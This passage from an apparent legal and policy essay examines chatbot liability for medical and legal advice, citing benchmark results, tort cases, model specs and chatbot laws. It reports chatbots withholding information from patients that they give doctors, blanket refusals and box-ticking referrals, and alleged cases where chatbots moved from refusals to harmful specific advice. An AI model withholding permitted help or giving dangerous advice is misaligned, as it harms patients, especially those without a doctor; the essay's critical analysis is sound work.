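Opus also scored a sample of the answers for harmful omissions, from 0 (none) to 4. Averages ranged from 0.79 for Opus's own answers to 2.28 for Llama 4's. Scores for dangerous advice, on a separate scale, were lower for every model. Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omissions than answers to doctors. Gringras left GPT-5.2 out of that comparison because the model returned blank replies to a third of the doctors' questions.

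The size of the gap depends heavily on who scores the answers. It was 0.22 when scored by Gemini 3 Flash, which was not among the models tested, and most of that came from Llama 4, which also gave doctors poor answers. The gap for Opus's answers was 0.65 when Opus scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did. Two physicians who graded 100 answers agreed with Gemini about as well as with each other. Opus had scored only seven of those answers, giving them an average of 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.

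The physicians' scoring guide counts a referral to an emergency department as a usable way forward, which may explain part of the difference. A checklist of specific actions gives better evidence of withholding. On eight of the pairs, the models gave doctors 82% of the listed actions likely to set off safety training, and patients 69%. For other actions, the figures were 73% and 71%. But Opus also graded the checklist, and the doctor's and patient's questions differed in more than who was asking.

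*IatroBench* gives some evidence that chatbots tell patients less than they could, in scenarios chosen to provoke such withholding. It does not show that fear of lawsuits is the reason. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would have larger gaps. They did not, but five models are too few to rule out that relationship.

### Can withholding help be negligent?

Gringras thinks developers already face liability for what their chatbots leave out. In *Defensive AI*, he relies on section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a version of the undertaking rule. It works like section 324A, the rule in the case about Safeway's drug leaflets, but protects the person who receives the service. The helper is liable if his carelessness increases that person's risk of harm, or if the person is harmed by relying on him.

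Gringras imagines a woman who tells a chatbot that she has constant headaches, worsening side vision and unexplained weight loss. The system recognises the signs of a pituitary tumour but tells her that headaches are common and screens strain the eyes, and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. She stops worrying and waits. Gringras compares this to *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), in which staff moved a woman who had fallen ill in a department store to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store did not have to help her, but by moving her it had kept her away from anyone who might have called an ambulance.

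He thinks such claims would be unusually easy to prove. Some courts require only that the carelessness increased the risk, so the woman would not have to show that she would certainly have gone to a doctor. Her lawyer would also have a transcript, and could give the same model the same symptoms while posing as a doctor to show what it had left out of her answer.

The argument works well for false reassurance but is weaker for refusals. Telling a patient to go to an emergency department doesn't make her feel safe. A fuller answer to a doctor's question also shows only that the model could have named the tumour, not that it identified the tumour while talking to the patient and withheld it. Gringras's claim that developers withhold systematically rests on early *IatroBench* results, which look less damning for Opus now that an independent judge has scored them.

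Section 323 could even encourage refusals. It applies only to someone who has begun to help, so a developer could escape it by declining every question about symptoms. In the model above, it would raise the penalty for half-answers but not for blanket refusals. A revised abstract by Gringras (2026) offers defective design as an alternative theory, since the chatbot that serves doctors is a better design that already exists. That theory might cover refusals too, as a smoke alarm that stays silent can be defective. The developer would reply that a general-purpose chatbot isn't sold to diagnose tumours the way a smoke alarm is sold to detect smoke.

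### Where people go after a refusal

The harm a refusal does depends on what the person does next, and there is little evidence about what people do. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026), Etkin and Joralemon call blanket refusals about drug interactions an abdication that "drives patients toward less reliable sources". The essay about Sam Nelson's death makes the same assumption. The assumption is plausible, but Etkin and Joralemon cite no measurement of it.

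*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to observing it. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. After ChatGPT refused one user, she switched to Gemini, which gave her some guidance. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. A third accepted that the response was a precaution but still felt that nobody could help. The professionals generally preferred referrals because they thought a chatbot's own crisis advice was too unpredictable.

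These are a few volunteers' recollections, but they suggest that a referral helps people who can reach the care it recommends. Tang and colleagues worry that regulation will favour standard replies that are easy to defend in court over replies that fit the person.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that worry. The audit, run in September 2026, used 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots. Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January. But when the user declined, some chatbots dropped the subject at once and others repeated the advice ten times. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking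 it. The audit can't show whether the law caused the referrals, but it shows how easily a chatbot could comply with a rule that checks only for a referral.

### Evidence that liability improves care

The best evidence that liability makes people more careful comes from hospitals. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals increased after states capped the damages patients could recover for pain and suffering. The caps reduced the cost of being sued. The states were Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina, according to a review of the working paper on the law site Jotwell. According to the same review, the evidence from car accidents is mixed.

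Most research on doctors is less encouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between liability risk and quality of care. An editorial published with it, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warns that the review pooled very different measures of legal risk, which may have hidden real effects. The editorial also notes that doctors often misunderstand the law and don't respond to actual differences in their legal risk.

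Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but found no decline in treatment when states capped damages. If chatbots are similar, a duty that specifies what good care requires, such as checking a drug database, may do more to make answers safer than larger damages awards would.

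Developers may respond to liability more than doctors do, because a developer can change every answer at once and employs lawyers to follow the law. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models how a redesign could reverse the usual prediction. In this model, a doctor decides whether to use an AI tool that is less accurate for some patients. Moderate liability makes the doctor use it too little for those patients. High liability makes the manufacturer supply a tool that is equally accurate for everyone, and the doctor then uses it again, even too much. My invented example would likewise change if a large enough threat led the developer to fix its errors.

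Character.AI responded to lawsuits from several families partly by withdrawing a service. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision. If the chats did teenagers more harm than good, withdrawing them was careful.

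*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who lost a way of coping because of the age limits and wanted the company to block sexual material instead of removing emotional support. One AI safety expert asked California's health department to warn parents to watch their children's mental health after the cutoff, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The ban may not have kept out the most determined teenagers, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that it was easy to sign up with a false age.

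### Who loses under each rule

A patient who can telephone her doctor loses little when a chatbot refuses to answer. Suppose a right answer is worth $2 to her and $100 to a patient with no doctor, and a wrong answer costs either of them $1,000. The first patient is better off with a refusal if more than one answer in 501 is wrong, while the second is better off with one only if more than one in 11 is wrong. A chatbot that errs once in 100 answers should then refuse the first patient and answer the second. Even if a wrong answer did twice as much damage to the second patient, because no doctor would catch it, she would still be better off with the answer.

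A single standard of caution for everyone is therefore hardest on people without a doctor. Under the publisher rule they get answers, but they are the least likely to have an error corrected, and they cannot recover damages if it injures them.

Legal advice raises the same problem. Graciela Dela Torre had a lawyer, and a refusal from ChatGPT might have kept her from dismissing him. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* blames the dispute on OpenAI's failure to build a system that gives legal information but refuses to practice law. That design would have spared Nippon Life, which is claiming $10.3 million. But a tenant who has a broken boiler and can't afford a lawyer would then have to work out the law on her own.

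Even a right to sue may not help her much. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that suing takes the expertise and money that people lack when they turn to AI for legal help. Many providers also limit their liability by contract, and a young company may not have enough assets to pay a large judgment, so it has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. The paper proposes insurance as a remedy. If an insurer paid without a lawsuit, injured users would be more likely to be compensated, and the provider would face a predictable premium instead of a ruinous claim. The premium would still have to depend on how often the system made errors, or the provider would have little reason to improve the system.

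### An experiment that could settle it

Part of the dispute is about how developers respond to liability. The European Union's new product liability rules, which take effect in December 2026, offer a partial test. Researchers could put the same medical questions to chatbots in Europe and the United States before and after that date, and have doctors judge the answers without knowing where they came from. If errors fell in Europe and refusals did not rise, liability would seem to have made answers safer. If European chatbots began refusing questions they used to answer correctly, it would have made answers scarcer. The test would fail if developers offered the same model in both places, so a stronger version would compare American states with different duties and require developers to report any differences in what they offer.

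The other part is about what happens to users. A developer could choose medical questions that some doctors think a chatbot should answer and others think it shouldn't, then randomly give consenting users a refusal with a referral, a direct answer, or an answer after follow-up questions. Researchers would then ask what each person did next, whether they reached a doctor, and whether they came to harm. They would have to report results separately for people without a doctor, since an average across all users could hide a large loss to that group.

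Serious injuries are rare, so the trial would need hundreds of thousands of people in each group to detect a difference as small as the one in the invented example. Only a large developer has that many users, and it may not want to know the answer. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

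## What each choice would mean for the design of an assistant

A developer that lets its chatbot answer questions about medicines still has to decide what an answer should contain. The same patient would get noticeably different replies depending on which view of its duty the developer adopts.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose she writes that she has COVID-19, that her doctor's office has just prescribed Paxlovid, and that she takes verapamil. She asks whether the combination is safe. The four replies below and the personal details in them are invented.

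A good reference work would give her the general fact and its source:

> Ritonavir, one of the two drugs in Paxlovid, slows the breakdown of verapamil and can raise its level in the blood. This can cause low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. The US label advises caution, monitoring and possibly a lower dose of verapamil. Source: FDA prescribing information, 2025.

A pharmacist would start with the danger that her own message reveals:

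> Please don't take the first dose until I've called your doctor's office, which I'll do now. Paxlovid can make your verapamil much stronger, and you could faint. Does the office know you take verapamil? What else do you take, and do you have any kidney or liver trouble? Doctors sometimes prescribe the two together, so you may still be able to take Paxlovid, but you need to start it within five days of your first symptoms. Please don't stop verapamil on your own.

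A doctor would look at her records, ask for whatever was missing, and decide:

> You take 240 milligrams of verapamil for blood pressure, and your kidneys are fine. This morning your pressure was 134 over 80 and your pulse was 76. At 71 you have a lot to gain from Paxlovid, so start tonight. I'm prescribing 120 milligrams of verapamil instead of 240 until three days after you finish the Paxlovid. Check your pressure and pulse twice a day. If the top number drops below 100, your pulse drops below 50 or you feel faint, call me before taking any more.

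Another competent doctor might have kept the dose and watched her more closely, or chosen a different antiviral.

The loyal personal adviser in this example is not a doctor, but has known her for a long time:

> Last spring you halved a pill yourself because you hate phoning the doctor. I'm asking you not to do that with verapamil. The pharmacy is open until nine, and I've written out your medicines and the question to ask. I'd like you to get Paxlovid if you safely can, but the pharmacist may know something I don't. Nobody pays me if you choose one drug over another. Shall I check on you tomorrow, and may I keep a note of this?

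| | Must know | Should ask | Must warn of | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | The published interaction and its date | Nothing | The general danger | To apply it to her |
| Pharmacist | The medicines and allergies on her record | What else she takes, and whether the doctor knows | The danger her own facts reveal | To redesign her treatment |
| Doctor | Her dose, kidneys, pulse and blood pressure, and why she takes verapamil | Whatever is missing | Signs that the plan is failing | To choose a dose without those facts |
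| Loyal adviser | Her aims and habits, and the adviser's own conflicts of interest | What she wants, and what to remember | Her own risky plans, and those conflicts | Payment for steering her |

The loyal adviser's reply contains much less medical content than the doctor's, so a developer could accept a duty of loyalty without letting its chatbot choose anyone's dose.

### What a designer has to decide

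An assistant modeled on a reference work would ask no questions, one modeled on a pharmacist would ask a few, and one modeled on a doctor would ask as many as the decision needs. Asking helps, since Bean and colleagues found that people often leave out necessary details, but a patient who is asked six questions before she gets an answer may give up. The warning not to start both drugs yet doesn't depend on how well her kidneys work, so the assistant should give it before asking about them.

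Sources are easier to show for the reference answer than for the doctor's. The label supports the statement that Paxlovid raises verapamil levels, but not the advice that this patient take 120 milligrams. If a chatbot puts one link under both statements, its recommendation appears to have the label's support. A better design would mark where the published fact ends and the recommendation begins.

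A chatbot can also express uncertainty the way pharmacists and doctors do, by saying what it has not checked and what would change its advice. For example, it can tell the patient that it does not know her pulse and that a slow pulse would make the combination more dangerous. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is less specific, because it applies equally to every sentence.

A referral needs to specify whom to ask, when, and what to ask them, as in "ask your pharmacist tonight whether to lower your verapamil". "Consult your doctor" leaves out the deadline and the question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of someone on a video call who asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. OpenAI counts a reply that only recommends professional guidance as a violation because it "refuses to be helpful".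 The company prefers a reply that says the grip looks loose and suggests a video on handling knives.

Of these choices, following up moves a chatbot furthest from a reference work. A message the next morning might reveal that a patient is getting dizzy. But a developer that promises to check on her takes responsibility for doing so, and it has to decide what happens if she doesn't reply. A doctor's office could phone her. Most developers have nobody to do that, so a chatbot should probably offer to remind her to measure her blood pressure and make clear that no one is monitoring the results.

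### Memory improves the answer and enlarges the duty

A chatbot with a record that the patient mentioned verapamil can warn her about the interaction even if she asks only whether to take Paxlovid with food. Memory makes the answer much better, but it also means the developer could be at fault if the chatbot fails to warn her. Under the Illinois court's reasoning about Wal-Mart, a company that collects such a fact for the patient's benefit should act on it.

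A developer could avoid this by keeping medicines out of the chatbot's memory, which would protect the company but leave her without the warning. A more useful design would keep a dated list of medicines that she can see and correct, and check it whenever she asks about a drug. The list could still be out of date or include her father's medicines because she once asked a question for him, and someone suing her might try to obtain it.

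OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and added rules on memory that address some of these risks. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model should not use stored information just because it is available. It should weigh the benefit of using the information against the chance that it is outdated, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. It should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and ask when something is unclear or sensitive. In OpenAI's example, a model drafting a message to a woman's colleagues must not reveal a pregnancy she once mentioned to it.

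For the Paxlovid patient, these rules suggest asking, "You mentioned verapamil in November. Do you still take it?" The risk of fainting easily justifies mentioning the drug in a private chat. KIberblick reports that the model should also answer fully if a user asks how it used her stored information. But a patient who doesn't know that verapamil matters won't think to ask whether the chatbot considered it, so answers about medicines should list the stored facts used even when she doesn't ask.

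Erickson would have a chatbot ask about privacy at the start of each conversation and explain what the user gives up by choosing more of it. But the user can't yet know what she will need, so it would be better to ask when she first mentions a medicine. The chatbot could say, "Shall I remember this so I can warn you about interactions?" If she says yes, the chatbot's question also becomes a promise, much like the Michigan pharmacy's claim that its computer would detect harmful interactions. A developer that wants informed consent to memory can hardly avoid telling users what the memory is for, which gives them a reason to rely on it.

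### Could a chatbot be a librarian?

A reference librarian talks with one reader at a time and asks questions to find out what that reader really wants. But under the American Library Association's guidelines on medical, legal and business questions, librarians help people find and use sources and do not interpret them or give advice. So a personal conversation doesn't have to become a consultation, because the questions can be used to find a source rather than to make a judgment about the reader.

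A librarian who hears that the patient takes verapamil would find Paxlovid's current label, open it to the section on interactions, and perhaps show her a reliable interaction checker. If the patient asked, "So can I take it?", the librarian would suggest asking a pharmacist.

A chatbot could do most of this, but it would have to give up summarizing. A librarian can hand over a page without interpreting it, but a chatbot that shortens the page has to choose which warnings to keep, as PDX's software did for Safeway's leaflets. A strict librarian chatbot would display passages word for word with their dates, much like a search engine that asks better questions. It would also have to keep to this role for the whole conversation, even when a user who wants an answer asks again in different words. In the suits over Sam Nelson and Scott Winters, the chatbot allegedly began with refusals or referrals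 and ended up giving specific advice.

Designing the assistant as a reference work would give the developer a stronger claim to a publisher's protection. Users would lose a great deal, because the drug label was written for prescribers. A frightened patient who reads that "caution is warranted" still doesn't know whether to swallow the tablet. The loss would be largest for people who can't ask a professional afterwards, and for those who use AI to understand a test result or diagnosis, because explaining a result is interpretation, which a librarian leaves to others.

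The reference role seems better suited to particular questions than to a whole product. When competent doctors disagree, as they might about a fashionable diet, a chatbot can show the main positions and their evidence without choosing for the user. Refusing to explain a clear label when the danger is immediate would protect only the developer.

### What developers say their models should do

For legal, medical and financial questions, OpenAI's 2025 Spec directed the model to give information without the "definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give, and to add a brief disclaimer or referral. In its example, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. The approved reply gives a sudden drop in blood pressure as the typical cause, lists dehydration and "certain medications" among the possible reasons, and recommends standing up slowly and seeing a doctor if the dizziness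 is severe or frequent. The rejected reply only states the diagnosis.

That approved reply goes further than a librarian would, but it leaves out the question of which medicines the user takes. That is the most important question for someone on verapamil who started Paxlovid yesterday. The rule seems designed to prevent overconfident answers, and it did less to prevent incomplete ones.

The October 2026 revision organises the Spec around five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work people can rely on. That sounds like a professional adviser's role, but it leaves open which profession's norms are relevant, and a librarian's norms forbid interpreting the label while a doctor's require it.

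OpenAI also wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked without making the decision for her. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, takes this to mean that the AI should warn people who are about to do something foolish and then let them do it. Doctors must also leave the final choice to a competent patient, so letting the user decide does not imply a lower standard of advice. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model how to handle difficult cases. Whether to help a patient who wants to halve her verapamil is one such case.

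OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models, and from users, who can direct the work only within the limits the others have set. This arrangement does not make the model a fiduciary, as a lawyer is. A lawyer also works within limits, but a business that pays for her office can't overrule her client.

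OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies described a more modest role, barring the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that people could still ask ChatGPT for medical and legal advice and the changes were essentially an attempt to limit liability. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a way to get medical advice, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong defends putting some responsibility on users, who she says should understand that the machine is not their mother, mechanic or doctor.

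The current wording is narrower. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. They also forbid anyone from implying that the AI has professional credentials. A patient who asks about her own verapamil no longer seems to break the rule on tailored advice, though the terms of service that OpenAI cited in the Winters case rule out diagnosis and treatment.

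Under the new wording, a start-up that used OpenAI's model to choose patients' doses, with no clinician involved, would probably violate OpenAI's policy. If ChatGPT chooses a dose for a patient who describes her kidney function, she seems to need no less protection from OpenAI than from the start-up. OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT only gives information, but whether that is true depends on what ChatGPT tells her.

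The published rules also don't reliably predict what she will get. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In OpenAI's tests of compliance with an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100. A patient's lawyer might use the Spec to show what care OpenAI itself thought appropriate, much as CVS's own policy required the longer form that Robert Cottam never received. This legal risk could discourage developers from publishing ambitious rules.

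Of the three companies, Anthropic goes furthest towards making its assistant a professional adviser. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude favours frank advice tailored to the person's situation over defensive caution. It suggests asking what a conscientious professional would do in Claude's position, while recognising that Claude often can't verify what it is told or consult a colleague. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules. Anthropic's terms are more cautious than its constitution. Bloomberg Government lists the company among those that use disclaimers to shift liability, and Judge Rakoff noted in *Heppner* that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Users who receive the advice the constitution calls for have good reason to rely on it, so the gap between stated aims and terms is wider at Anthropic than at the other two companies.

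Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. According to the trade publication THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail the task if it can succeed only by getting around the rules. These rules suggest an obedient employee, who could work equally well for a library or a clinic. If a clinic forbade dosing advice, the model should say that it can't help with the dose and not look for a way around the ban. An earlier update to Microsoft's service agreement, quoted in Digital Trends' *Microsoft says again AI is no replacement human expertise*, was more specific, saying that the company's AI services were not "substitutes for professional advice".

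### A role that changes with the question

A developer could let the assistant's role change during a conversation, since one person may want a definition and a dose within the same minute. Such an assistant answers general questions as a reference work does and shows its sources. If the user discloses a fact that makes a drug dangerous for her, it acts as a pharmacist would, first warning her and then asking for any other information it needs. If she asks it to choose between options, it recommends one when a mistake would be minor. When a mistake could cause serious injury, it explains the options and what a doctor would need to check, but declines to make the final choice. It always follows the prohibitions on taking payment to steer her and using her confidences against her.

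An assistant designed this way handles the earlier examples fairly well. It gives the label's answer when someone asks whether the two drugs interact. It gives a warning when a patient whose medicine list includes verapamil asks about food. It tells the patient with weak kidneys who wants to halve her dose why the kidneys matter and whom to call that night.

An assistant that adjusts its level of care to what the user says fails when the patient doesn't know which facts to disclose. Someone who takes verapamil but asks only how to take Paxlovid appears to have a simple reference question. The developer can partly fix this by having the chatbot ask about other medicines whenever a drug carries a boxed warning about interactions, even if the user hasn't mentioned taking any.

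A second weakness is harder to fix. If the chatbot wrongly classifies two drugs as safe together, it will also rate the question as low-risk, so it will be least careful when it is wrong. An outside drug database can catch this error for known interactions, but it would not have helped Winters, because a database of drug pairs can't identify a blood clot.

The design can also discourage honesty. If mentioning weak kidneys gets patients a referral instead of a direct answer, some will learn not to mention them, or to claim to be doctors. The chatbot then gives a confident answer based on incomplete or false information. To discourage this, the chatbot should always respond to a disclosure with something useful, such as a more specific explanation or a list of signs to watch for, even when it withholds the dose.

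The hardest case is a patient with nobody to call. Suppose it is late on the fifth day of her illness, she has no doctor, and the Paxlovid is left over from her sister's prescription, so no professional has considered whether she should take it. The chatbot can direct her to an all-night pharmacy or a telephone clinic, and tell her not to combine the drugs until someone has checked. If she can't reach anyone before midnight, she loses her chance to start Paxlovid on time. A doctor in the room could measure her blood pressure and decide, but the chatbot has only what she tells it. The developer must choose in advance whether that is enough.

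## What legislators and regulators have done and could do

Legislators have mostly left developers to decide what chatbots owe the people who ask them questions. The chatbot laws that American states have passed since 2025 mainly regulate what a chatbot claims to be, which tasks it may take on, and what it does when a user is in danger. They offer little to a patient whose chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and then wrongly told her that Paxlovid and verapamil do not interact.

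### Posing as a professional

California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use titles implying they could practise a health profession. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies that ban to companies that develop or deploy AI systems, whether the title appears in an advertisement or in the system itself. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. An app called "AI Doctor" might break the ban on titles even if it makes clear that no human is answering.

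Governor Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it is now in effect. The boards that license doctors, pharmacists and other health professionals enforce it and can seek an injunction. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

A false credential makes people trust an answer for a reason unrelated to its quality, so the law removes a source of misplaced reliance. But it sets no standard for the answer. If ChatGPT told Scott Winters to stay in his recliner without claiming to be a doctor, it did not break this law.

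### Keeping therapy for licensed people

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars companies from providing or advertising therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's professional regulation department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm. The money goes to the department, and the Act gives injured clients no right to sue.

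It is unclear whether the Act covers a general-purpose chatbot. The Act defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which could describe a long conversation about panic attacks. But it exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. A developer would say that its chatbot is self-help material, like Dacey's book of probate forms. That argument weakens once the chatbot has discussed one person's panic attacks with them for months.

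The ban makes the most sense for an app sold as a therapist, because buyers would expect a therapist's competence. But it does not provide therapists, so someone who can't afford one may lose the chatbot and get nothing in its place. After the Supreme Court's decision for the Colorado counsellor, a developer might also challenge the Act as a restriction on speech.

### New York's bill on professional advice

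The original version of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025) would have come close to writing the professional-adviser view into law. It would have barred a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill covered medicine, pharmacy, law and several other professions. Users could have sued for their actual losses, and for lawyers' fees if the violation was wilful. Proprietors could not have avoided liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

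The missing licence did not prove negligence in the chiropractor's case, *Brown v. Shyne*, but under the bill the patient would not have had to prove negligence. She would have needed to show only that the chatbot had given advice reserved to a professional and that the advice had caused her a loss.

Critics attacked the bill's vagueness. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill reached far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess what information chatbots could lawfully give. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) predicts that it might increase lawsuits more than it curbs unlicensed practice. Another problem is that the bill did not penalize refusals, so developers could have avoided lawsuits by having their chatbots decline to answer.

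In May 2026 the sponsors replaced the central rule, in effect moving New York to California's position. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025) now only forbids an operator to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a licensed practitioner, real or fictitious. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and the operator is not liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. The bill's title still mentions liability for damages, but the bill no longer includes a right to sue for them.

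Even that version has not become law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that lawmakers adjourned in the first week of that month. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the two-year session ends this December.

### Crisis protocols and children

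American law rarely requires anyone to help a stranger, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break.

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so a general-purpose assistant with memory may well count as a companion. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator that complies can still face other claims, because the statute leaves every other legal duty in place.

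A protocol is easy for a court to check, and referring someone to a crisis line can save a life and costs the developer almost nothing. But the September audit suggested that a developer can comply by making a referral that does little good. From July 2027 operators must report how many referrals they made, which won't show whether anyone called the crisis line.

Newer laws go further for children. A California law named after Adam Raine limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Newsom signed it in September with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). New York followed in October with a ban on twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, in force from 1 January. Violators could face damages, an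 order to shut the chatbot down, and the destruction of data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

States can also act without new chatbot laws. Levy reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Deception is a useful legal theory for an adult who relied on a wrong answer, because the case can depend on what the company led her to expect.

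### The FDA and consumer chatbots

The FDA's authority over a product depends on what the product is for, which the agency judges mainly by what the maker claims. Software that advises patients does not fit the exemption for software that supports doctors' decisions, but a chatbot does not become a medical device merely because people ask it about their medicines.

A company that sold a chatbot for adjusting heart medicines would therefore probably need the FDA's permission, while a general assistant that gave the same patient the same answer probably would not. Developers thus have a second reason to write that a health feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", because the statement helps keep the product outside FDA regulation even if it may not persuade a jury.

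FDA regulation could also leave an injured patient worse off. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the agency's most demanding form of device approval bars most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. Most devices reach the market by easier routes that do not bar such claims.

### Federal bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, careless warnings or breaking an express promise about the product, and strictly liable for selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Terms of service could not waive these rights.

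Its definition of design includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour that emerges, so a developer could not excuse an error by saying it was unplanned. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which the European directive leaves out. A user who lost money by following a chatbot's share tip could therefore sue, as could someone who missed a court deadline because of a wrong answer.

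The bill is less clear about what a plaintiff must prove. It requires her to identify a reasonable alternative design if she claims careless design, but it sets out strict liability separately. If courts read the bill literally, she could avoid that requirement, the hardest part of her case, by claiming strict liability instead. Any harmful answer might then count as a defect, which is what critics of the product view fear.

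The AI LEAD Act also differs from New York's bill on who should pay. New York's bill exempted a developer that merely licensed its technology, so a clinic using OpenAI's model would have been liable for the model's advice. The AI LEAD Act holds the developer liable first, and the clinic only if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That order seems better because the clinic can't retrain the model.

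The bill has not moved beyond introduction, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. But interest in liability has grown in both parties. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The act might help the elderly father whose daughter asked the question for him. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

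Federal law could also take rights away. The AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it, and would let states keep stronger protections. Two other drafts are less generous to the states:

- A bipartisan House draft would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
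- A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The "duty of care" in the Senate draft differs from the one in negligence law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The patient's claim rests on judge-made state law that applies to everyone, including drivers and shopkeepers. An override limited to statutes about AI would leave her claim intact, but one broad enough to cover negligence would abolish it, and the proof sent to the commerce secretary would not compensate her.

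### Four ways to write a general rule

To compare the broader options, suppose a chatbot makes three mistakes. It tells the patient that her two drugs are safe together, and she faints and breaks a hip. It tells a tenant that she has until Friday to respond to an eviction claim when the deadline is Tuesday, and she loses her home. It tells a student that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988, and he loses a mark in an exam.

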